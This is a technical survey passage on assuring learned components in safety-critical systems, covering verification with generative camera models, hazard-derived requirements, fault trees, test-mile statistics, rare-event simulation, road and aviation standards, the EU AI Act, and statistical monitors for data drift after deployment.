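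One solution is to replace the camera with a model that has a limited amount of variation. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins an image-generating network to the controller. The combined network takes the state of the system as its input instead of an image, so the analyst can use existing closed-loop methods. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a similar model, which can be written as

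$$\text{image} = p(x, z), \qquad z \in Z.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, and $z$ is a short list of numbers that stands for everything else that affects the image. The set $Z$ limits how much the image can vary for a given state.

The analysis divides the starting states into cells. For each cell, it first simulates many combinations of $x$ and $z$ to look for a failure. It also calculates bounds on all the images the model can produce from the cell with any $z$ in $Z$, then on the controller's possible actions, and finally on the next states. If the result is too imprecise, it can divide the cell further. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a few simulations to choose which variable to divide, preferring the one that most affects the controller's actions.

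The proof then depends on the additional assumption that the model's range of images covers whatever the real camera will record, or at least leads to the same range of actions. If the model's training data didn't include images with low sun, the proof may not apply when the sun is low. A larger $Z$ makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also enlarges the reachable sets, which makes the proof harder.

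*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) analyses aircraft landing using a mathematical model of how the camera image depends on the aircraft's position, instead of a learned camera model. It writes this model as a network with weights set by hand. Engineers can inspect such a model more easily, but the proof still doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as dirt on the lens.

A learned camera model is itself a surrogate for the real camera. Engineers can compare it with only a finite number of recorded images, so confidence in the proof still depends partly on test data.

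## How much test evidence a system-level safety claim needs

Tests and proofs of a component support a safety claim only if someone has worked out what the component must do for the host system to be safe. Engineers do this through hazard analysis. They start from a hazard, look for component errors that could cause it, and turn the result into a requirement that testers can check.

### From a hazard to a requirement

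Consider a car that brakes automatically when a learned detector finds an obstacle in its lane. The hazard is that the car gets too close for braking to prevent a collision. Suppose the detector can recognise obstacles from 40 metres away and analyses ten images a second, and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond. At a speed $v$ and a deceleration $a$, the longest harmless gap in detection is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{40 - v^2/(2a)}{v} - 0.4.$$

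At 50 km/h on a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the detector has 1.5 seconds, or about 15 images. On a wet road, with 4 metres per second squared, it has 0.7 seconds, or seven images. Above about 76 km/h, a perfect detector would be too late even on a dry road, so the developers have to limit the speed or extend the detector's range.

The length of a detection gap determines which errors matter. If a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of images, independently each time, the probability of seven misses in a row is negligible, at $0.01^7 = 10^{-14}$. Another detector might recognise 99% of obstacles in every image and the remaining 1% in none. It has the same miss rate per image but causes the hazard at one obstacle in 100. The requirement should therefore apply to whole encounters with obstacles, not single images.

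The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the car meets obstacles. If the developers accept one such hazard in 10 million hours of driving, and the car meets an obstacle once every 100 hours, the probability of a dangerous miss can be at most

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-2}} = 10^{-5}$$

per encounter. The requirement then reads: within the operating domain and at speeds up to 50 km/h, the detection system may miss at most one obstacle in 100,000 for longer than 0.7 seconds after it comes within 40 metres. These numbers are invented, but a real analysis needs an equivalent for each, and any of them can be wrong. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because sudden braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a collision from behind.

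### A fault tree for a missed obstacle

A fault tree is a diagram with the hazard at the top and its possible causes below. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce the hazard, the analyst adds their probabilities. If the causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent.

Suppose the car has a camera and a radar, each with its own detector, and brakes if either finds an obstacle. The tree is:

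- The car does not brake for an obstacle if either of these happens:
  - The camera and the radar both miss it, for separate reasons.
  - A single cause makes both of them miss it.

Each sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's misses comes from causes that affect both. With $p$ as the miss rate of one sensor, the probability that both miss is

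$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ this is $0.0001 + 0.00000081$, or about one in 10,000. The shared causes make a system failure about 100 times more likely than the independent calculation suggests. They account for over 99% of the remaining risk, so making the separate misses ten times rarer would hardly help. To meet the requirement of one in 100,000 with these sensors, the developers would have to bring $\beta$ below about 0.9%.

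Heavy spray, a common power supply or a wrong map can affect both sensors. Learned components add another shared cause of failure, their training data. Two networks trained on the same drives may both fail to recognise an overturned lorry because those drives didn't include one.

Testing each sensor separately measures $p$ but not $\beta$. In 10,000 encounters with both sensors running, each would miss about ten obstacles. With $\beta = 0.1$, both would miss the same obstacle about once, compared with an average of 0.01 times if their misses were independent. A tester therefore needs far more encounters to show that shared causes are rare than to measure either sensor's miss rate.

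A standard fault tree also gives each cause a fixed probability, so it models feedback poorly. If a late detection leads to hard braking, the front of the car dips and the camera's view changes, which may make the system more likely to miss the next detection. Where such feedback exists, the probabilities should come from closed-loop tests of whole encounters.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

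$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a steering network that passed all 90 of Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios would have a 95% upper bound of about 3.3% on its failure rate, so it might still fail one scenario in 30. Showing that the braking system meets its requirement of at most one dangerous miss in 100,000 encounters would take 300,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every 100 hours, that is 30 million hours of driving. Staged encounters on a test track would be quicker, but the developers would have to show that they resemble real ones.

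The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ with one failure and about $6.3/n$ with two. Testers therefore have to report every failure, including those they consider atypical.

### Failure-free miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would need

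$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Kalra and Paddock call this distance a theoretical lower bound because it assumes that no one dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Even a fleet ten times safer would have a death about a quarter of the time. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. This would take 100 cars about 400 years.

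*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites three estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement on human drivers: 5 billion from RAND, Kalra and Paddock's institute, for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50% and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It objects that all three calculations use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection hardly applies to RAND's figures, because the 275 million miles come from the binomial distribution and Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian only where they expect more than 30 failures.

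The distance needed depends on the type of harm. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths, so the failure-free distance for injuries is only about 4 million miles. The time needed depends on fleet size. At Kalra and Paddock's speeds, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months, but a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already released them.

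### What breaks the rule

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, drawn from the conditions of use, and run on a single version of the system. Developers often break these assumptions.

If the 90 scenarios were nine scenarios with ten slight variations each, and all ten variations of a scenario always gave the same result, the tester would have only nine independent results. The upper bound would be 28% instead of 3.3%.

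The failure rate on scenarios the developer chose isn't the failure rate on the road. It may be too high if the scenarios are unusually hard, or too low if they are familiar. If developers fix each failure and repeat the same tests, a perfect score mainly shows that the fixes worked. The 50 forecasts with the retrained Chinese radiation emulator had this weakness. Developers can also bias the result by ending the tests as soon as the score looks good.

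Strictly, the count of test miles goes back to zero each time the software changes. A fleet of 100 cars with monthly updates would drive about 1.8 million miles per version. If no one died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 167 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. Earlier miles can count if the developers show that the change cannot have introduced new failures. This is difficult for a retrained network, because retraining can alter all of its parameters.

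**Test conditions that differ from use.** Suppose the system fails only in snow, which makes up 10% of use but 1% of the tests. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is $3/(0.01n) = 300/n$. The bound over all conditions of use is a tenth of that, or $30/n$, which is ten times the $3/n$ given by the rule of three.

### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can run more tests than a fleet, but ordinary random sampling is still inefficient when failures are rare. To measure a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about 96 failures, which takes almost 10 million simulated encounters.

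Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the probability of conditions $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ is their probability in the simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I$ is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if not. Suppose the braking system only fails when a pedestrian steps out less than ten metres ahead. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the system then fails one time in ten. The tester can simulate only these encounters and give each failure a weight of $1/10{,}000$. Fewer than 1,000 runs are enough for the same precision.

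The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the system also misses overturned lorries at 40 metres, a tester who simulates only pedestrians will never see those failures, and the estimate will be too low without any warning. A safer choice of $q$ gives every condition some chance of being selected, but requires more runs.

Splitting is useful when danger builds up over many steps. The tester defines stages on the way to a collision, such as ever shorter times to impact. When a run reaches the next stage, the tester saves its state and starts several new runs from there with different random events. If one run in ten advances at each of five stages, the probability of a collision is $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 20%, provided that the restarted runs are varied enough. Ordinary sampling would need about 2 million runs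 for the same precision. The stages must reflect the real route to failure. Stages based on time to impact, for example, would miss a system that suddenly steers off an empty road.

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the probability of a collision in real traffic, which a search for counterexamples, such as Bak and Tran's backward search, cannot do. The estimate is only as good as the simulator and the assumed frequency of conditions. If pedestrians step out at close range in one encounter in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting it. Errors in the simulated images or the car's movements also bias the estimate in ways that more runs cannot correct. A small statistical error therefore does not show that the estimate is accurate, because the uncertainty about the simulator is much larger.

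### Whether test numbers can support very low failure rates

The problem is most extreme in aviation. European certification guidance for large passenger aircraft allows a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft about once in a billion flight hours at most. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. No one can run such a test, and certification has always relied on other evidence as well, such as design analysis and controls on the development process.

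Kalra and Paddock similarly conclude that test driving cars cannot by itself provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods. A researcher whose group had reworked their problem framed it differently in December 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Nobody would develop a car without many precautions, the researcher argued, so the realistic question is how much the test driving adds to the confidence people already had.

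As a simplified example, suppose the engineers are 90% confident before any test driving that the fleet has the human death rate, and think that otherwise its rate is ten times as high. About 7.6 million miles without a death would raise their confidence to 95%. If the alternative is only twice the human rate, they need about 69 million miles. Both figures are far below 275 million only because the engineers started at 90%, so the final 95% is unfounded if that initial confidence has no sound basis.

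The initial confidence has to come from a structured argument. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. For the braking system, it might rest on five claims:

- The limit of 0.7 seconds follows from the car's speed and brakes.
- Each sensor meets its required miss rate in every kind of weather in the operating domain.
- Fewer than 0.9% of the misses share a cause.
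- The car never exceeds 50 km/h while it relies on the system.
- The tested software is the released software.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a single overall failure rate. But doubts about individual claims weaken the whole argument. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the five claims and their doubts are independent, they should be only 77% sure that all five hold. People who write a safety case for their own product also have an incentive to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

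Simple statistics can expose such overconfidence. The researcher in the mailing-list discussion recommends checking whether the evidence would support a claim under the best possible conditions, with independent tests and no changes. If it would not, the claim is certainly too optimistic. A claim that passes this check may still be too optimistic, because those conditions may not hold in practice.

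Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects to relying on net failure rates, even accurate ones. A company can compare its driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones, or count only some types of crash. A good average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. If a fleet cut total deaths from 100 to 60 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 40, many people would reasonably reject it.

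Structured arguments are most justified for claims about deaths and catastrophic aircraft failures, which no feasible test before release could settle. For common, less serious harms, direct testing can provide most of the evidence, and a developer who offers only an argument should have to explain why.

### Standards for road vehicles

Three voluntary standards cover different parts of this work for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, applies to learned components and other AI in production vehicles, except mopeds. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in the AI. According to ISO's description of the draft, it covers deriving safety requirements, checking that data are good and complete, designing the system to contain failures, testing, and collecting evidence for an overall safety argument.

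ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, test the dangerous scenarios they know about, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It requires a complete argument and an independent assessment, but does not prescribe a particular test method or number of test miles.

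### Aviation and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the evidence that developers must supply about a component's data, training and testing. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes three definitions as central: how people will use the system, the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and the conditions for which the learned component is designed.

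EASA (2026) also expects robustness tests, representative data, control of software versions and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should match the risk. A software tool needs separate approval if people rely on its outputs without fully and independently checking them, but may not need it otherwise.

Most of this material is still guidance or a proposal. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a third issue, which adds systems that work with little or no human intervention, and accepted comments on it until 12 August. In November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules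 for each area of aviation.

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no failure rate or number of tests. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, backup or fail-safe plans can contribute to robustness. The article's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn in use. It therefore doesn't cover a steering network with fixed parameters, even though that network's outputs affect its later inputs.

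| Document | Main evidence before release | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data and test results that support a safety argument | Voluntary; published December 2024 and marked for revision since February 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Known dangerous scenarios tested, low remaining risk from unknown ones | Voluntary; published 2022 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case with independent assessment | Voluntary; third edition published 2023 |
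| EASA's learning assurance material | Evidence for data, training and performance in a declared operating domain | Guidance and proposals |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Law, but not yet applicable |

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems shortly before most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Under *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

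Even with the new dates, Article 15 will not apply directly to every product. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), only a few articles of the Act apply to one group of products, and Article 15 is not one of those articles. Cars and aircraft were already in this group, and the new regulation moved machinery into it. However, the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, mentions medical devices, machinery and aviation equipment together under the August 2028 date.

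For these products, the requirements apply through each industry's own rules. The Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules, and it must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection for machinery, not dropping it. By contrast, Article 15 could apply directly to a hospital alert if the alert counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

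Under the Council of the EU's text, safety components include any component whose failure would endanger people or property, even if its only purpose is to save fuel or time. A fast surrogate inside a control system can therefore qualify, and a hazard analysis is the natural way to check whether it does.

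## Detecting data drift during deployment

The tests in a safety case cover conditions before release. To detect data drift afterwards, engineers use a monitor, a program that tracks a measurable signal and raises an alarm when the signal suggests a change.

### Four signals a monitor can follow

| Signal | Changes it misses | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Concept drift | Immediately |
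| Outputs and stated uncertainty | Concept drift, confident errors on new inputs | Immediately |
| Difference from the reference | Faults in the reference, errors in unchecked cases | Seconds to months later |
| Outcomes of the host system | Errors that the host or its users compensate for | Last, sometimes after harm |

Inputs and outputs are available immediately, but a monitor needs a batch of them to detect a change in their distribution. Monitoring outputs misses concept drift, just as monitoring inputs does, because a network with fixed parameters returns the same output and uncertainty whenever it receives the same input.

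Outputs can also be hard to interpret. If a hospital alert usually flags 5% of patients and starts flagging 12%, the alert may have become unreliable, or the ward may have admitted sicker patients. The rate may also stay at 5% even if the alert starts to miss one kind of patient and flag another kind needlessly.

The difference from the reference measures the error directly, although hospital staff may have changed a patient's outcome by acting on the alert.

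The host system's outcomes, such as forecast errors or a car's distance from the lane centre, are closest to the actual hazard. But their causes are hard to trace, since a forecast can also get worse because a satellite has failed. A host system that damps the learned component's errors can hide that the component is deteriorating until conditions change.

### Fixed programs and ageing plants

The only drift that an emulator of a fixed program faces is a change in its inputs. The program returns the same answer for the same input until somebody edits it, and a version record shows when that happens. Monitoring the inputs is therefore especially useful for emulators, provided that the inputs stay within the range that the offline tests covered.

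A surrogate of a physical plant can also become inaccurate because the plant itself changes. Suppose the surrogate predicts the temperature of water leaving a heat exchanger from the flow and the incoming temperature. As scale builds up inside the pipes, the outlet temperature may shift by 4 degrees for the same inputs, so monitoring those inputs cannot detect the change.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, review models that receive measurements from a particular machine and help control it. They point out that offline tests can cover the operating conditions systematically, whereas measurements during use cover only the conditions the machine reaches. If a plant runs at half power all summer, its surrogate model could become wrong at full power without anyone noticing.

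Chen and colleagues also explain why it is hard to decide how much error should trigger an alarm. A surrogate's RMSE may be only weakly related to the performance of the controlled system, and a threshold that suits one operating condition may not suit another. A hazard analysis can help set the threshold.

### A cumulative sum test on errors

A small rise in the average error is easy to miss when individual errors vary a lot. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over many checks:

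1. Measure the mean error $\mu_0$ under normal conditions.
2. Choose an allowance $k$, which is the extra error to ignore, and an alarm level $h$.
3. Start with $S_0 = 0$. After a check finds an error of size $e_t$, calculate
$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \mu_0 - k).$$
4. Raise an alarm when $S_t$ reaches $h$.

Under normal conditions each check lowers the sum by $k$ on average, so it stays near zero. If the mean error rises by more than $k$, the sum tends to grow. The floor at zero stops a long period of good results from delaying a later alarm. Engineers commonly set $k$ to half the rise they want to detect.

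### Spot checks against the reference

Running the original program at every step would cancel the speed gain from an emulator, so engineers can run it only at some steps. Suppose the mean error in these spot checks rises from 1.0 to 1.5. With an allowance of 0.25, each check then adds an average of

$$1.5 - 1.0 - 0.25 = 0.25$$

to the sum, which reaches an alarm level of 5 after about 20 checks. If the engineers check one step in 100 and each step covers 20 minutes, detection takes

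$$20 \times 100 \times 20 \text{ minutes} = 40{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 28 \text{ days}.$$

This is 28 days in the host system. A climate simulation may cover that period in minutes of computing, but a live control system would produce unreliable outputs for almost a month.

More frequent checks shorten the delay but use more computing time. The Chinese radiation emulator ran about 6.7 times as fast as the original code. Checking one step in 100 would reduce the speedup to about 6.3 times, and checking one in ten would reduce it to 4.0 times but cut the delay to under three days.

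A weather model contains many columns of air, so engineers could check a random 1% of them at every step with roughly the same amount of computing. On a 12.5-kilometre global grid, 1% is still about 30,000 columns. Twenty checks would take less than seven hours. However, the same clouds persist from one step to the next, so successive checks would be less independent than checks a day apart, and the engineers would need a higher alarm level.

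The timing of the checks also matters. A day has 72 steps of 20 minutes, so a check at every 72nd step would always fall at the same time of day. At a given place, an emulator of sunlight might then be checked only at night.

As in offline tests, a good average can hide a local failure. If the error in typhoons rises from 1 to 11, and typhoons affect 1% of the checked columns, the overall mean rises by only 0.1, which is less than the allowance of 0.25, so the sum does not tend to grow. A separate sum for typhoons would rise quickly if the checks included enough typhoon columns.

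### The trade between false alarms and delay

A lower alarm level gives faster detection but more false alarms. The table shows the trade for the example above, using a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 27 checks (38 days) | 8 checks (11 days) |
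| 5 | 142 checks (197 days) | 17 checks (24 days) |
| 10 | 2,070 checks (8 years) | 37 checks (51 days) |

Doubling the level from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 15 times rarer. The delay of 17 checks at level 5 is a little shorter than the simple estimate of 20, mainly because the floor at zero discards runs of unusually low errors.

Less scatter allows both fewer false alarms and a shorter detection delay. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an alarm level of 5 would give a false alarm less than once in 100,000 checks, and the delay would still be about 20 checks. Averaging each check over many columns is one way to reduce the scatter.

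Real errors often include a few very large values, which make false alarms more common than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues warn that streaming data may violate the assumptions of independence or stable conditions that thresholds often rely on. Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate more realistically by running the monitor on long stretches of stored errors from normal operation and counting the alarms.

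### A two-sample test on inputs

When correct answers arrive late, a monitor can compare recent inputs with those from the approval tests. A two-sample test calculates how surprising the difference would be if both sets came from the same distribution. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

1. Take $n$ inputs $x_i$ from the approval tests and $m$ recent inputs $z_j$. Scale the variables so that they have similar ranges.
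2. Choose a measure of similarity. A common one is
$$\kappa(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$
which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. The median distance between inputs is a usual choice for $\sigma$.
3. Add the average similarity within each set and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets:
$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}\kappa(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}\kappa(z_j,z_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,z_j).$$
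4. Mix all the inputs, divide them at random into sets of the original sizes and calculate the value again. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Raise an alarm if the original value is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones.

MMD can detect changes that don't affect the mean. Suppose the old inputs are −1 and 1, and the new inputs are 0 and 0. Both sets have a mean of 0, but with $\sigma = 1$ the formula gives 0.35 instead of 0. Because the test compares whole inputs, it can also detect new combinations of familiar values, such as the flow speeds in the pipeline experiment.

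The shuffling in step 4 assumes that the inputs are independent. A week of weather data contains far less independent information than its number of time steps suggests, so the test can flag an ordinary warm spell as drift. Shuffling whole days or weeks reduces this problem, and comparing July with earlier Julys avoids false alarms caused by normal seasonal change.

With large samples, a test can flag differences too small to matter. A million inputs in each set are enough to detect a difference in means as small as a hundredth of a standard deviation, which may have no practical effect. Repeated testing also leads to false alarms. If a test runs daily with a 1% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97%.

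### A bound on false alarms over unlimited time

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) explains why the usual correction for repeated tests works poorly here. A monitor runs indefinitely, so the correction would need ever stricter thresholds. A conformal test martingale avoids this by accumulating evidence in a single number $M_t$, which behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the method to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. It uses the same ranking of scores as conformal prediction intervals:

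1. Give each new case a score $s_t$, such as its error or its distance from the training inputs.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far. With $u_t$ as a random number between 0 and 1 that settles ties, calculate
$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t: s_i > s_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i \le t: s_i = s_t\}}{t}.$$
An unusually large score gives a small $p_t$.
3. Choose a betting function $b$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. A simple example is $b(p) = 1.5 - p$, which bets that large scores will become more common.
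4. Start with $M_0 = 1$ and calculate $M_t = M_{t-1}\,b(p_t)$.
5. Raise an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

If the scores are exchangeable, the values of $p_t$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each bet then multiplies the money by 1 on average, whatever happened before. Ville's inequality gives the bound

$$P\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, or after $T$ bets if it never does. The game is fair, so the expected final amount is still 1. If the chance of reaching $1/\alpha$ is $q$, the expected amount is at least $q/\alpha$, so $q \le \alpha$. This holds for every $T$. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) illustrates, an alarm level of 100 limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the monitor.

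The method can also react quickly. If every new score falls in the top 10%, $b(p_t)$ is about 1.45, and the money grows from 1 to 100 in 13 steps. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% adds only about six steps.

A late change is harder to detect because, with this betting function, the money shrinks by about 4.5% in a typical step while nothing has changed. After 1,000 normal cases, it would take more than 120 extra unusual ones to bring the money back to 1. The software in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* therefore offers a version that combines bets with different starting times, which is more sensitive to late changes and keeps the bound. *WATCH* (2025) adjusts the size and direction of the bets based on earlier values of $p_t$.

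The bound covers only false alarms on exchangeable data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested such a monitor on five streams of real forecasts, using its alarms to control updates to a correction added to fixed forecasting models. On artificial exchangeable data, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real streams it kept raising alarms, which Han and Qu traced to the scores rather than to a fault in the program.

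Successive states of a weather model, a car or a patient are not exchangeable either, so an alarm may correctly signal a violation of exchangeability but still be useless. Han and Qu also point to systems in which the monitor changes the component that produces its scores. Each alarm then alters later scores, which makes exchangeability even less likely.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Data drift, or distribution shift, does not always worsen a component's performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if it makes performance excessively worse than under normal conditions.

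Suppose an emulator has a mean error of 0.5 in clear air and 1.5 in cloud, and half of the approval cases were clear, so its overall mean error was 1.0. If 80% of the new cases are clear, the error falls to 0.7, and if only 20% are clear, it rises to 1.3. As long as the inputs within the clear cases and within the cloudy cases are distributed as before, the MMD is the same for both changes, and an input monitor would raise the same alarm whether the error fell or rose. In the heat exchanger, by contrast, the error grows with no change in the inputs.

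*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a drift alarm with three possible causes. A shop's website records fewer visits from young people, and a monitor reports drift in the inputs of a model that predicts which customers will leave. If an advertising campaign for older customers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young customers behave, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, the engineers have to repair the software. The input statistics look alike in each case, so the engineers also need error logs and information about the campaign.

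Where correct answers are available, a monitor can test for harm directly. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies Ville's inequality to a limit on the expected loss. A simple test of this kind sets $z_t = 1$ if a check finds an unacceptable error and $z_t = 0$ otherwise. For a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$ and a bet of size $\lambda$, it calculates

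$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda(z_t - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The bound holds as long as the chance of failure at each check, given everything that happened before, is at most $\varepsilon$, because the average factor is then at most 1. The inputs may change in any way, and the cases do not have to be exchangeable.

The drawback is that detection can take many checks. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\lambda = 4$, each failure multiplies $M_t$ by 4.96 and each success multiplies it by 0.96. If the true failure rate rises to 5%, the monitor needs about 110 checks to reach an alarm level of 100. At one check every 2,000 minutes, as in the emulator example, this takes about five months.

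### Tracking error with few or no labels

When correct answers, or labels, are scarce, engineers can combine them with error estimates from a second model, much as the *Sim2Val* method combines road tests with simulated driving. This is the idea behind prediction-powered monitoring. Suppose a second network estimates an emulator's error at all 10,000 steps and the engineers run the original program at 100 of them. The estimates average 1.2 over all the steps and 1.3 over the checked ones, where the true error averages 1.5. The combined estimate is

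$$1.2 + (1.5 - 1.3) = 1.4.$$

If estimated and true errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining the estimates with the true errors found by checks can be as precise as using almost 2.8 times as many checks alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* applies a sequential test to such combined estimates and limits the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred.

Without labels, the monitor has to assume that some other quantity changes with the error. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proposes two signals for pretrained networks on tabular data, one for whether a shift has occurred and one for the resulting harm. A practical detector raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. The harm signal relies on the network's stated confidence, so a low value can mean that there is no harm or that the confidence is badly wrong. The paper also concludes that no absolute bound on false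 alarms is possible once the distribution has shifted.

Another option is to compare the predictions of several models and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for assuming that error on new data is always higher than on training data. Such methods also tend to raise alarms about harmless shifts.

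### Learning to Test

In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to detect a harmful shift in a physical system from its inputs alone. They define a system as stable if the probability of a dangerous movement is at most a tolerance $\alpha$. For example, a pendulum is stable if it swings past 35 degrees in at most 10% of cases. The developers have recordings of inputs and movements from a safe period, but after deployment they see only inputs, such as the forces on the pendulum.

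Testing any change in the inputs would cause too many false alarms, so the method first learns which features of the inputs matter for stability:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each input into a short code. A second network uses the code to reconstruct the movement, and training gives extra weight to underestimates of dangerous movements. Training also spreads the codes evenly over their range.
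2. The developers fix the encoder and apply it to separate recordings with known outcomes. This gives one distribution of codes for stable cases, $R_0$, and one for unstable cases, $R_1$.
3. They build a comparison set with an unstable fraction of $\alpha/2$, the middle of the safe range.
4. They simulate many batches with unstable fractions from 0 to $\alpha$ and measure each batch's distance from the comparison set, for instance with MMD. For each fraction they find the distance that 90% of batches stay within, and the largest of these becomes the alarm level.
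5. In use, they encode a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if its distance is above that level.

The calculation behind this is simple if stable and unstable cases keep their old codes. With a fraction $p$ of unstable cases, the new codes have the distribution $(1-p)R_0 + pR_1$. Their distance from the comparison set, apart from sampling error, is

$$\left|p - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right| D(R_0,R_1),$$

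where $D$ is the distance measure. For $\alpha = 10\%$, every safe fraction lies within 5 percentage points of the middle, and every unsafe one lies further away.

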